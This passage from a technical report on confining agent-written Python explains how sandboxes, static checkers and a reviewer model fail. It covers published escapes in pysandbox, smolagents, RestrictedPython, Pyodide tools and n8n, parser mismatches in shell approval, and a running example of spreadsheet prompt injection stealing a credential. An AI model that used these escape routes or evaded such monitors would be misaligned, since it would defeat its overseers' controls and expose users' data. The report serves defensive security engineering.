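Stinner fixed both in version 1.5.1, but he took the second as proof that the design could not work, writing that "a single bug is enough to escape the whole sandbox." Blocking `open` was not enough if an unrelated function could read a file while reporting an error. Someone deciding which functions belonged in H would have had little reason to include a compiler. To be sure of finding every such case, a reviewer would have had to read the core of Python, which was more than 126,000 lines of C in version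 3.4.

The protections had also made pysandbox nearly useless. Programs couldn't delete an item from a dictionary, and the application couldn't pass its own objects into the sandbox. Stinner concluded that it was impractical for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`. Several companies had asked him about using it in production. Tismer (2013), another participant in the discussion, had been about to use it in production when he saw its flaws.

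Stinner advised putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. Coghlan (2013), another CPython developer, replied in the same thread that he trusted only platform-level mechanisms, such as Linux containers, and even those only slightly. He considered even Lua, a much smaller language, hard to secure inside an application's own process.

### LocalPythonExecutor's repeated fixes

Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* described LocalPythonExecutor as rebuilt "from the ground up". The rebuilt part walks the syntax tree, but the values it handles are still CPython's own objects, with their usual links to other objects. The developers therefore faced much the same object graph as Stinner.

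The first published escape, CVE-2025-5120, let an attacker run any code on the host. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.17.0. The flaw was reported in version 1.14.0, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, doesn't identify which version introduced it and lists every earlier release as affected.

Databases rate its severity differently on a scale from 0 to 10. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) gives it 7.6, the later OSV entry gives 9.9, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-30998 · Hugging Face · Smolagents* (2025) gives 10. The 7.6 is for an attack that requires some user action and damages only the flawed component. The two higher scores are for an attack that requires no user action and causes damage beyond that component, and the 10 also includes a complete loss of confidentiality. It's not obvious which score is right for an agent. The analyst does take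 an action when she asks for a summary, but she has no reason to think it dangerous. The damage would certainly extend beyond the interpreter, because the interpreter runs in the application's process.

CVE-2025-9959 followed in September 2025. The executor did not fully check attributes whose names begin and end with two underscores, which Python uses for many of its internal links. Version 1.21.0 fixed this. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) notes that an attacker must use prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code, which is not hard to do if the agent reads other people's spreadsheets.

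That fix was incomplete, according to GCVE (2026), another database of flaws. Its March 2026 entry reports that a development version of 1.25.0 still had the problem in several of the functions that evaluate calls and particular kinds of statement. An interpreter that walks the syntax tree has separate code for each kind of node, and every piece that can read an attribute or call a function has to apply the same check. According to the entry, an exploit was public and the vendor had not responded. At the end of May 2026, Snyk, a security company, listed no fixed version for a code-injection flaw that affected the executor in 1.21.0 and all later versions.

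### A flaw beneath RestrictedPython's guards

The LocalPythonExecutor flaws were gaps in its checks. CVE-2025-22153 was a bug in CPython, so it could be used to bypass RestrictedPython even if every guard worked correctly.

The flaw was a type confusion, in which the interpreter treats a piece of memory as one type of object when it holds another. In CPython from version 3.11 until 3.13.2, a program could trigger it by using `try` with `except*`, a statement for handling several errors at once. Following an arrow in the graph uses Python as its designers intended, but a program that exploits a type confusion can do things the language doesn't define, so rules about attributes won't necessarily stop it.

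Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025) scores the flaw at 7.9 and lists RestrictedPython from version 6.0 until 8.0 as affected. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025), RestrictedPython's maintainers thought the flaw should be fixed in Python itself, and some Python versions already had a fix. In the meantime, the maintainers removed support for `except*` in RestrictedPython 8.0. This was effective but removed a language feature from the sandbox, as many of Stinner's repairs had done.

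The case also shows a limit of refusing unknown syntax by default. Once the maintainers had allowed `except*`, their sandbox's safety depended on C code they hadn't written.

### The open link in Pyodide

Pyodide's best-known escapes used the bridge that lets Python code handle JavaScript objects, so they didn't need to break out of WebAssembly's block of memory.

Pydantic's mcp-run-python, a tool for running a model's Python code through Pyodide, left this bridge open. Any program could use it to change the JavaScript server running it, according to OSV's *GHSA-pfv4-wmph-5gc6* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-25905. An attacker could, for example, use one short program to replace the server's file-reading tool. From then on, the replacement would send each file elsewhere as well as reading it, while the server appeared to work normally.

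A second flaw in mcp-run-python, CVE-2026-25904, came from its network settings. The tool ran under Deno with network permissions that included the host's own internal address. Software often trusts requests from that address because they normally come from the same machine. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25904* (2026) warns that a program could send requests to local databases and other internal services.

Both flaws affect every version up to 0.0.22, and neither has a fix, because Pydantic has archived the project. Users are advised to stop using it.

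n8n, a tool for connecting services and automating tasks, had the same flaw in the bridge. Its workflows can include steps written in Python. From version 1.0.0 until 2.0.0, anyone allowed to edit workflows could run commands on the host with the same privileges as n8n, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025). BeyondMachines' *Critical sandbox bypass reported in n8n automation platform* traces this to the bridge, which gave Python code direct access to the internals of Node.js.

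The n8n flaw has a severity score of 9.9. The similar flaw in mcp-run-python has a score of 5.8, although it is described as "critical". The lower score is based on the assumption that an attack is difficult and does limited damage. A developer who decides what to patch from the scores alone would treat two versions of the same mistake very differently.

In graph terms, the bridge is a single arrow to a point from which code can reach the whole JavaScript runtime. It is much easier to find and cut than the scattered links inside CPython. But Pyodide provides the bridge by default, so a developer has to know about it and close it.

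### n8n's replacement

n8n responded by replacing the Pyodide design. Its new task runner executes ordinary Python in a separate process, after a check of the program's syntax tree. Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* describes this as a more secure form of isolation. It was optional from version 1.111.0 and became the default in 2.0.0.

Researchers soon found ways around it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes an escape through string formatting and exception handling. Both techniques were already known, since RestrictedPython blocked the `format` method of strings and errors had given access to trusted code in pysandbox in 2013.

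GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) records another escape. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* attributes a third to built-in Python objects that the sandbox had not restricted enough. Two more escapes, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026), allowed any code to run in the task runner's container. A milder flaw, recorded in GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026), let a program bypass the syntax-tree check and get into the runner's own module. VulnCheck's *n8n* classifies this flaw as an "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", a weakness shared by all blocklists.

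The version numbers below come from the same entries, except those for the first flaw, which come from AhnLab's *N8n Security Update Advisory*, and the one for the second, which comes from Corgea's *n8n has a Python sandbox escape*.

| Flaw | Published in 2026 | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-0863 | 18 January | 2.3.5, 2.4.2 and releases after 1.123.14 |
| CVE-2026-25115 | 4 February | 2.4.8 |
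| CVE-2026-27494 | 25 February | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-42234 | 4 May | 1.123.32, 2.17.4, 2.18.1 |
| GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp | 16 June | 2.25.7, 2.26.2 |
| CVE-2026-49444 | 23 June | 1.123.48, 2.21.8, 2.22.4 |

That makes six flaws in a little over five months. Exploiting each one required an n8n account, and most also required permission to edit workflows. A compromised agent that builds workflows for its user would have that access.

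The potential damage depended on where the runner was. In internal mode, the default, an escape could give an attacker control of the whole n8n installation. In external mode, which n8n's official Docker image uses, the runner has its own container, and INCIBE considers this a significant reduction in risk. NVD points out that an attacker might still interfere with other tasks on the same runner. For example, someone else's workflow could expose the analyst's spreadsheet if both went through a shared runner.

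### An interpreter built without the links

In most of these escapes, code could reach something powerful through an object it had been given, and a guard failed to block that access. One response is to build an interpreter in which no object provides such access.

PyPy, an alternative Python interpreter, took this approach. A trusted program starts a special version of PyPy as a separate process. When the untrusted code tries to read or write anything, the interpreter sends a message through a pipe to the trusted program, which can carry out the request, refuse it or substitute something else. The untrusted code can use the whole Python language because no safety rule depends on which attributes it reads. The pipe separates everything in R from everything in H. Monty's suspended calls work on the same principle.

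In reply to Stinner's announcement, Fijalkowski (2013), a PyPy developer, wrote that "PyPy sandbox does work". *Sandboxing Python* (Stinner, 2012) quotes a message with the more modest argument that PyPy leaves reviewers far less code to check than CPython does and makes memory errors much harder to find. The message doesn't claim that PyPy has no bugs. Stinner agreed that the design looked better, but objected that some people were still using CPython and needed security too.

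Monty's design protects well against escapes that follow chains of attributes. A program in Monty can't follow such a chain to a password in the application's memory, because only data passes between the program and the application. Stinner had begun moving pysandbox to a separate process before he gave up, and complained that he then had to convert every object into data to pass it between processes. That conversion also removes the references between objects that an escape would follow.

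However, the graph includes only the moves that the language allows. A memory error in the interpreter can let a program make other moves, as the type confusion in CPython did. Monty is written in Rust, which prevents many such errors, but Monty still had a memory fault in April 2026.

Even without memory errors, a logic mistake in the code that carries out requests can be enough for an escape, because that code has to perform operations that the untrusted program can't. For this reason, Cappos, Dadgar and colleagues (2010), in *Retaining Sandbox Containment Despite Bugs in Privileged Memory-Safe Code*, described flaws in the standard libraries of secure sandboxes as a major threat. They criticised designs that put all their security checks in one large body of trusted code. In Monty, the privileged code includes the code that handles mounted directories and every host function that a developer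 adds.

Removing the links therefore makes a reviewer's job smaller and better defined, though people can still get it wrong. A reviewer of Monty or PyPy has to check the interpreter's memory safety and the code on the far side of the pipe, rather than the behaviour of every object in CPython, as pysandbox required.

### What a list of patched flaws proves

A published flaw shows that a particular version could fail in a particular way. It doesn't show whether other flaws remain after that one is correctly fixed. The number of published flaws also depends on how many people are looking for them. Six flaws in n8n's runner might mean that it was unusually weak or that researchers became interested in it after the first one.

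A long period without newly reported flaws is just as hard to interpret, because it may not mean that the sandbox has matured. Stinner's history of pysandbox mentions no new flaws for about two and a half years, from around spring 2011 to autumn 2013. Then a challenge gave people a reason to look, and they found two escapes within a day. A new interpreter with few published flaws deserves the same caution.

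The recurrence of similar flaws is more informative than their number. The reported gap in the fix for CVE-2025-9959 suggests that the developers repaired some instances of a problem without removing its cause. The open bridge appeared in two separate Pyodide products, and n8n's new runner had trouble with string formatting and exceptions years after other projects had learned about both. This pattern is to be expected if developers keep cutting the graph's arrows one at a time in a system that creates them by default.

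These failures don't prove that nobody could secure CPython from within. `rexec` had too few maintainers and pysandbox was one person's hobby, so neither shows what a large, well-funded team could achieve. But the burden of proof is now on anyone who offers such a sandbox for hostile code. They would need to show that their list of links is complete and that they can keep it complete when Python changes. Patching past escapes quickly doesn't establish either.

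## Can static analysis decide whether code is safe to run?

The guards of a restricted interpreter work while the program is running, so an attack can get through if they miss one step. Static analysis offers a chance to stop the attack before the program starts. If a checker could read the program that the analyst's agent wrote and reliably predict that it would open her credential file, the agent could discard the program without running it.

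No checker can do this for every program. The proof starts from a simpler question, which Alan Turing settled in 1936.

### From the halting problem to the credential file

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever finishes. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is that it will finish.

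Now suppose that somebody has built a perfect checker for the credential file. It reads any program and always answers correctly whether that program will ever open the file. Take any program `p` and any input `x`, and write a new program around them:

```python
def q():
    simulate(p, x)
    open_credential_file()
```

1. The first line runs `p` on `x` inside an interpreter with no access to real files, so `p` can't open the credential file itself.
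2. If `p` finishes, `q` goes on to its second line and opens the file.
3. If `p` never finishes, `q` never gets to its second line.
4. So `q` opens the file exactly when `p` finishes on `x`.

The checker's answer about `q` would therefore solve the halting problem for `p` and `x`. Since that is impossible, the perfect checker can't exist.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to every property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. Sending data to an outside server is one example. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program contains the word `open`, which a checker can easily decide from the program's text.

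Every checker for a property like the first one must therefore fail on some programs, by rejecting a safe program, accepting an unsafe one, or never returning an answer. Adding a time limit only turns the missing answers into rejections or acceptances.

Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle work through every state a program might enter, but one gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, which is too many to check. Limiting the running time helps more. Running a program under supervision for its first 10 million operations shows whether it opens the file in that time, but this requires a sandbox, which the checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

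Checking is still useful. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about all programs, but most programs that an agent writes are nothing like `q`. Anyone can see which file the analyst's two-line budget program opens. A checker can also be sound, meaning that it never passes a program that breaks the rule, if its developers accept that it will refuse some harmless programs. Whether a sound checker is practical depends on how many harmless programs it refuses, which depends heavily on the programming language.

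### Words, trees and import lists

The simplest check searches the source text for banned words. A filter that bans `open` would stop the budget program, but it would also stop a program that prints "The shop is open". A check on the abstract syntax tree avoids that mistake because function calls and text are different nodes in the tree. The check can ban certain types of node or, more cautiously, allow only those on a list, as RestrictedPython does. An import check can likewise ban certain modules or allow only listed ones.

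KodeAgent, a library for building agents that write code, combines several of these checks. According to its *Code Security* page, a program can import only seven standard modules by default, including `json` and `re`. A second check scores suspicious patterns in the syntax tree and blocks the program if the total exceeds 15. Calling `exec`, which runs a piece of text as code, scores 10 and blocks the program immediately. Decoding a disguised string scores 5, and using a network module scores 2 or 3.

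Adding up points works poorly here because a single call can do all the harm. If the developer has allowed a network module, a program that uses it and decodes one string scores at most 8 and goes on to the next check, even though it needs only one connection to send out the analyst's key.

KodeAgent's page claims that obfuscation can't defeat the library's tree check, but also warns that none of its security features are "bulletproof". The warning is more credible, and the library sensibly runs the program in a container or cloud sandbox after all the checks.

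### Shell commands

Coding agents also submit shell commands, which are lines of text such as `git status` that a program called a shell interprets. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found several ways of checking these commands.

OpenAI's Codex compares the beginning of a command with rules that determine whether to allow it, forbid it or ask the user. OpenCode, an open-source agent, first parses the command into a tree. If the user chooses "always allow", OpenCode uses a list of about 130 entries to decide how much of the command the permission covers, so approving one `git commit` doesn't approve every `git` command. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, checks commands for 47 dangerous patterns after undoing common quoting tricks. It also blocks commands that match any of 12 patterns, even when the user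 has turned approvals off.

To undo quoting tricks, a checker has to imitate part of the shell's parsing, and it can get this wrong. *ParseGap* (2026) studied eight coding agents, including Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. All eight passed the approved text to a system shell, which parsed it again. If the checker and the shell interpret a line differently, the computer runs a different command from the one the user approved. A developer can prevent this by starting the program directly with a list of arguments, without a shell, but the agent then loses conveniences such as feeding one command's output into the next.

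Even a correct parse reveals little about a command that starts an interpreter. The command `python report.py` looks the same whatever the file contains, so a rule that allows every command beginning with `python` allows almost anything. Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python.

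### Names that exist only at run time

Python programs can work out a name while they run and then use it. Here is a harmless example:

```python
field = "to" + "tal"
print(getattr(invoice, field))
```

This prints the invoice's `total` attribute, but the word `total` appears nowhere in the program. The syntax tree contains two short pieces of text and an addition. A smarter checker could do the addition, but a program can also take the name from a file, a web page or a long calculation. In the analyst's case, the name could come from the supplier's spreadsheet. To know every value that `field` might have, the checker would need to know the program's behaviour on every input, which Rice's theorem rules out in general.

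The checker could refuse `getattr` altogether, but that would reject a lot of ordinary Python and still leave other functions that look up attributes. RestrictedPython's guards instead check the attribute name at run time, so that protection does not come from static analysis.

PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, both checked source code and restricted built-in functions, but neither defence worked. GitLab's *GHSA-pv2j-rghr-v5r9* (18 June 2026) describes a flaw in PraisonAI's code-execution tool. The flaw affects all versions of the `praisonaiagents` package before 1.6.59, which fixes it. The tool was advertised as having three layers of defence, but its default sandbox mode skipped one of them, a search for banned text.

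The second layer looked for banned attribute names in the syntax tree, so it missed names that a program assembled while running. The third layer replaced Python's `getattr` with a guarded version, but CPython's string formatting reads attributes through its own C code and never calls that version. A program could so read any attribute on the banned list, including those that lead to a function's global names. The severity score of 6.5 is for a flaw that exposes data but doesn't let the attacker change anything.

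The banned-text search might not have helped, because it too would have looked for names that weren't in the text. Two of the seemingly independent layers therefore relied on the name appearing in the code before it ran. The formatting problem was already known from RestrictedPython and n8n.

### A validator that ran the code

A checker can also give attackers a way in. Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, had a web address where anyone could submit Python code for validation without logging in. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) explains that Langflow parsed the code to find imports and function definitions, then tried to import each module and executed each definition to check for errors.

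Python doesn't run a function's body when it defines the function, so the developers had some reason to think this was harmless. But Python does immediately evaluate other expressions attached to the definition, and an attacker who put code there could take over the server. The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, affects versions before 1.3.0. GCVE (2025) classifies it as missing authentication and records that attackers were actively exploiting it.

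Sunkavally reported the flaw on 22 February 2025, and Langflow released version 1.3.0 on 31 March. The new version requires a login before validation but still executes the definitions. That matters less once a login is required, because Langflow lets every logged-in user run code by design and has no sandbox. The check was never static analysis, because it executed definitions in the submitted code. Parsing Python is normally safe in that no submitted statement runs, but importing a module or executing a definition can run arbitrary code.

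### A second model as reviewer

Checking code against a fixed list can't show whether the user wanted a file deleted. A language model might be able to judge this, because it can compare the code with the request. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions that simpler rules haven't already allowed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, followed by slower reasoning about any actions the check flagged.

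The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the tools' output, where injected instructions usually arrive. This is a good defence against instructions hidden in a spreadsheet cell, but it also removes useful evidence. If an attacker has replaced a helper script, the reviewer as described would receive the command that starts the script but not the script's contents.

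Anthropic reports that the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The stages missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Because there were only 52 of these real actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

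Auto mode is much better than a distracted person at stopping dangerous commands. Anthropic later showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each during a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so people protecting their own files might do better, but the gap is large.

Tests against deliberate attackers are harder to interpret. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without the reviewer, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of this result. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer more directly by inserting harmful actions into real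 coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of these actions at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from besthub.dev, gives a much worse figure at second hand. In the stress test it summarises, auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%). The test's scenarios were designed to vary the reach and risk of the actions, so the figure isn't comparable with ordinary use.

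A miss rate of 7% would be a serious weakness in a boundary, because an attacker can try again. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. Auto mode limits retries by handing control back to the user after three blocks in a row, but an attacker may need only one success.

### How often are the checkers right?

A checker's recall is the share of bad programs that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged programs that are bad. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested the detector underlying Code Shield, Meta's filter for code that language models write, against hand labels for 50 model-written samples in each programming language. The paper reported 96% precision and 79% recall, and cautioned that Code Shield was "not a panacea".

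Lunghi, Djire and colleagues got far less encouraging results in a newer evaluation, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026). They tested Semgrep and Bandit, two widely used checkers, on working Python programs written by three models. They judged the programs' security separately from the checkers, using security tests, live attacks or a language model, depending on the set of tasks. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models. The false-alarm column is calculated from the published percentages.

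| Task set | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 94% | 86% |
| BaxBench | 32% | 36% |
| SecEvalPlus | 4% | 2% |

A useful checker would have a much higher number in the middle column than in the right-hand one. On RiskyPy, the checkers flagged nearly everything, but their high recall is partly due to how the benchmark was built from tasks for which one of these checkers had flagged a sample solution. On BaxBench, which consists of web applications, warnings did not help predict whether an attack would succeed. On SecEvalPlus, the checkers missed almost every insecure program.

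The RiskyPy labels are uncertain too. When two experts independently judged 50 of the programs, they agreed on only 33. But BaxBench counted an application as insecure only if an attack on it worked, so its result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Lunghi and colleagues also returned the warnings to the models so that they could correct their code, much as an agent loop returns error messages. On RiskyPy, this significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but security itself improved significantly in only two. A model that revises its program until the warnings stop may just have produced a version whose flaws the checker can't detect.

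These evaluations looked for insecure code, meaning code with a weakness that someone might exploit later. A compromised agent can write a program that has no such weakness but is designed to steal a key. Tests of scanners for agent skills are closer to that problem. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task.

*SkillGate* (2026), which introduces its own scanner, ran several scanners on 1,500 harmless skill files. ClawVet raised false alarms on 50.4% of them, SkillScanner on 17.4% and SkillGate on 1.13%. Combining SkillScanner with a language model reduced its false alarms to 0.73%, but in that setting it found only 18% of the malicious files.

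False alarms add up in an agent loop. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash ran code about 42 times per task. A checker that wrongly stopped 17.4% of those programs would interrupt each task about seven times, and users would soon turn it off. At 1.13%, it would interrupt the agent about once every two tasks.

Near-perfect scanner results deserve some suspicion. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) presents a scanner based on a proof of soundness. It raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills and caught 250 of 270 malicious ones. But the harmless skills were artificial and built to contain nothing malicious, and the paper notes that soundness limits misses, not false alarms. Simple pattern matching found all 250, and the more sophisticated information-flow analysis found no others. A soundness proof doesn't rule out misses like the other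 20, because it applies to a mathematical model of the code, which may leave out something an attacker uses.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) separates cases in which a scanner missed the malicious part of an agent skill from cases in which it found that part but didn't block the skill. The second kind of failure comes from the rule for deciding what to block, so a better analyser wouldn't fix it.

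### Languages designed for checking

Static checking can work as a security boundary if the language makes the important facts visible in the code. Web browsers rely on this when they validate WebAssembly. Before running a module, the browser checks the types of every instruction's inputs and outputs. Jumps can go only to the beginnings or ends of marked blocks, and direct calls refer to functions by number. The runtime checks the target's type when the program computes which function to call, and it checks that every memory access stays within the module's own memory.

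Native Client, an earlier system from Google, had the harder task of letting browsers run ordinary x86 machine code (Yee and colleagues, *Native Client*, 2009). x86 instructions vary in length, so a program that jumps into the middle of one can make the processor read different instructions from those a checker examined. The same problem arises when a shell parses a command differently from a checker.

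Native Client solved it with strict rules about the code's layout:

- No instruction can cross a 32-byte boundary.
- A jump to a fixed address must land on the start of an instruction that the validator has checked.
- A jump to a computed address must first go through an operation that rounds the address down to a 32-byte boundary.
- The program can't modify its code after validation or make system calls directly.

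The validator and the processor therefore read the same instructions. Yee and colleagues wrote their validator in fewer than 600 C statements, so a person could review it thoroughly. The processor's memory-protection hardware confined the program's data, so the validator didn't have to predict every address.

The eBPF verifier protects the Linux kernel from the small programs that people load into it. It traces the possible paths through a program and tracks what each register, a small storage slot in the processor, could contain. It rejects the program if it can't establish that every memory access is within bounds, or if the analysis grows too large. It therefore rejects some safe programs, which programmers have to rewrite in a form it can verify.

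Each of these checkers enforces rules that are enough to keep a program within certain limits, and refuses any program that breaks them, even a harmless one. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because none of the checkers decides whether a program is harmless in general. A compiler can usually arrange code to meet the rules, so refusals are less of a problem than they would be for a model writing ordinary Python.

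Python lacks nearly all the properties these checkers rely on. The meaning of `f.read()` depends on what `f` is when the line runs. Even `a + b` can call a function defined elsewhere in the program. A program can replace functions, turn text into new code and import modules that run code as they load. It can also call libraries written in C, which a checker for Python source doesn't examine. Removing these features until the rest was easy to verify would break most of the libraries that make Python useful to an agent.

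Pyodide avoids the problem by applying the check to the interpreter. The browser or Deno validates the WebAssembly module that contains CPython and doesn't need to analyze the Python program that the module then runs.

Validation doesn't restrict what a program does with the functions it has been given, as the open JavaScript bridge in two Pyodide products showed. The guarantee also holds only if the validator is correct. Linux developers have fixed several errors in how the eBPF verifier calculates possible values, and distributions now commonly let only privileged users load eBPF programs.

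### Useful checks for agent code

For ordinary Python, a static check works best when its mistakes do little harm. It can reject a syntax error or an unsupported feature before the program changes anything. Aider, a coding agent that Barbaste and colleagues examined, runs three such checks on Python code and sends the errors back to the model. If the checks miss an error, it appears at run time, as it would have without them.

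A checker can also help decide which actions a person should review. Mistral Vibe, another of the eleven agents, automatically approves a short list of read-only commands and asks about the rest. This reduces the number of prompts, which may help people take the remaining ones seriously. Here too, an allowlist of simple commands is much safer than a blocklist of dangerous ones.

When an agent writes software for other people, static analysis has one advantage over any sandbox, because a tool such as Semgrep or Bandit may find a weakness in the code. A sandbox can confine the program while the agent tests it, but the weakness will still be there when the program runs on a customer's server. A reviewer can consider the tool's warnings without assuming that code with no warnings is safe.

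People can mistake a check for protection. The developers of Pi, a coding agent with no built-in sandbox, decided against a partial one inside the agent's own process because it "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". A banned-word filter is easy to misunderstand in the same way. If the analyst's agent has a filter but no sandbox, any program that gets past the filter can open her credential file with all the rights of her account.

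## How do the operating system and virtual machines confine code?

An operating-system sandbox removes some of the rights that a program gets from its user's account. It acts on system calls, so it applies regardless of how the program constructed a name or which library made the request.

The spreadsheet attack is a useful test of each mechanism. The injected program makes three system calls: `openat` to open the credential file, `connect` to reach the attacker's machine and `execve` to run another program. We assume a well-configured sandbox that gives the program Python, its libraries and the spreadsheet, but no network access.

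### Namespaces and bubblewrap

Processes on a Linux machine normally share one tree of files, one set of network interfaces and one list of processes. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of one of these. A new network namespace, for instance, has no connection to the outside until someone adds one.

Bubblewrap is a small program that creates namespaces and starts another program inside them. To confine the analyst's agent, it would work roughly like this:

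1. It asks the kernel for new namespaces for files, processes, the network and user accounts. The user namespace lets an ordinary account do the rest of the setup, because the account counts as an administrator only inside it.
2. It builds a new file tree, which is empty at first.
3. It attaches the folders that hold Python and its libraries, read-only, and the folder with the spreadsheet.
4. It gives up its extra rights and starts Python.

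When the injected program tries to open the credential file, the kernel looks up the path in the new tree and reports that no such file exists. The connection fails because the namespace has no route to any other machine. The injected program can start another program whose file is in an attached folder, but that program runs in the same namespaces and can do no more than its parent. When the sandbox's first process ends, the kernel kills every other process in the process namespace, so nothing keeps running after the task.

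This confinement depends on the kernel having no exploitable flaw in the system calls the program can still make. The same kernel controls access to the analyst's files, and an attacker who took it over could bypass every namespace.

User namespaces add to the risk because they give ordinary accounts access to parts of the kernel that only administrators could use before, and researchers have found many flaws in those parts. Ubuntu has restricted user namespaces by default since version 24.04, which stops bubblewrap from working until someone grants an exception. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Code describe how to grant one to bubblewrap alone. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of documentation for Codex, describes how to lift the restriction for the whole machine. Anthropic's method is safer because OpenAI's also opens those parts of the kernel to every other program on the computer.

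### Seccomp filters

Seccomp lets a process give the kernel a small filter that runs before every system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments, and it can allow the call, return an error or kill the process. A process can't remove its filter, and any process it starts inherits the filter.

A seccomp filter receives a system call's arguments as raw numbers. A program has to create a socket before it can connect to the internet, and the socket's type is a number, so the filter can refuse internet sockets. But the path argument of an `openat` call is only the memory address where the path's text begins. The filter can't read that memory, so it can't distinguish opening the budget from opening the credential file. The same applies to `execve`, so a filter can refuse either every new program or none. A filter installed before Python starts has to allow `execve` so that Python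 can start.

A filter works best with a program that needs few system calls. The original version of seccomp permitted only four, enough to read from and write to files that were already open, and to exit. A C program that reads numbers and prints an answer needs only a few more. Python has to search folders for modules, open them, load compiled libraries and manage memory before it runs the first line of the analyst's program. Libraries such as pandas also start threads and make further calls.

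*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sandbox for running answers to programming-contest problems. It allows 78 system calls for C and C++ and 312 for Python. Linux on ordinary PC processors has somewhat more than 350, so the Python list blocks only a small share of them. It can still block the most dangerous calls, such as the one that loads new code into the kernel, but an attacker can try to exploit each of the 312 allowed calls. That number was one team's choice, and many Python programs would run with fewer.

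This sandbox enforces its lists with ptrace, a debugging interface that stops the program at each system call so another process can inspect the call. Seccomp does the same check much faster inside the kernel, but the lists would be just as long. The sandbox also runs each program under a separate account, in a network namespace with no connections, and makes everything except the working folder read-only. The injected program could still see the credential file, and the kernel would let it open the file unless the file's permissions excluded other accounts.

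Confinement can also break correct programs. The developers ran the same programs for 8,234 contest problems in their own sandbox and in Firejail, a general-purpose sandbox for Linux. Programs for 7,058 problems passed in their sandbox, but only 6,851 did in Firejail.

### Landlock and Seatbelt

Landlock restricts which files a process can access, which seccomp can't do. A Linux process gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations it will need in each, and the kernel then refuses any other file access. The kernel applies the rules after it has worked out which file a path leads to, so a program can't get around them with `..` or a symbolic link. Setting this up requires neither administrator rights nor a user namespace.

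The injected program gets a "permission denied" error when it tries to open the credential file. It gets the same error when it tries to run another program, unless the rules permit execution from that program's folder. Any program it does start inherits the rules. Landlock's network control is weaker. Since Linux 6.7, it can restrict TCP connections, the most common kind, by port number but not by destination. Landlock doesn't cover some operations at all, so a confined program can still learn that a file exists and how large it is.

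A developer can combine Landlock and seccomp, using Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes this pairing in Codex. Both run inside the kernel they protect, so a single kernel flaw can defeat both.

The Mac equivalent is Seatbelt. A developer writes a profile of rules about operations, such as reading files under a given folder, making outgoing connections or starting programs, and the macOS kernel checks each operation against it. A profile can block all three of the injected program's requests by path or destination type. It also has to restrict messages to the Mac's background services. A service runs with its own rights, so if the program can get a service to open a file for it, the profile's rule about files doesn't help. The macOS kernel, including Seatbelt, and every service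 that the profile lets the program contact must therefore be free of flaws. The command that coding agents use to apply these profiles still works, though Apple has long marked it as deprecated.

### Containers

A container combines several of these Linux mechanisms. Docker, the best-known container system, starts with an image, a file tree containing a program and the libraries it needs. It runs the program in its own namespaces, removes most administrator rights and applies a seccomp filter. It can also use control groups, a kernel feature that limits the memory and processor time of a group of processes.

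The credential file isn't in the image, so the injected program can't find it unless someone has attached the analyst's home folder. The injected program can start another program if the image contains it, but that program stays in the container. The connection succeeds by default because Docker gives new containers network access, which the person who sets up the sandbox has to turn off.

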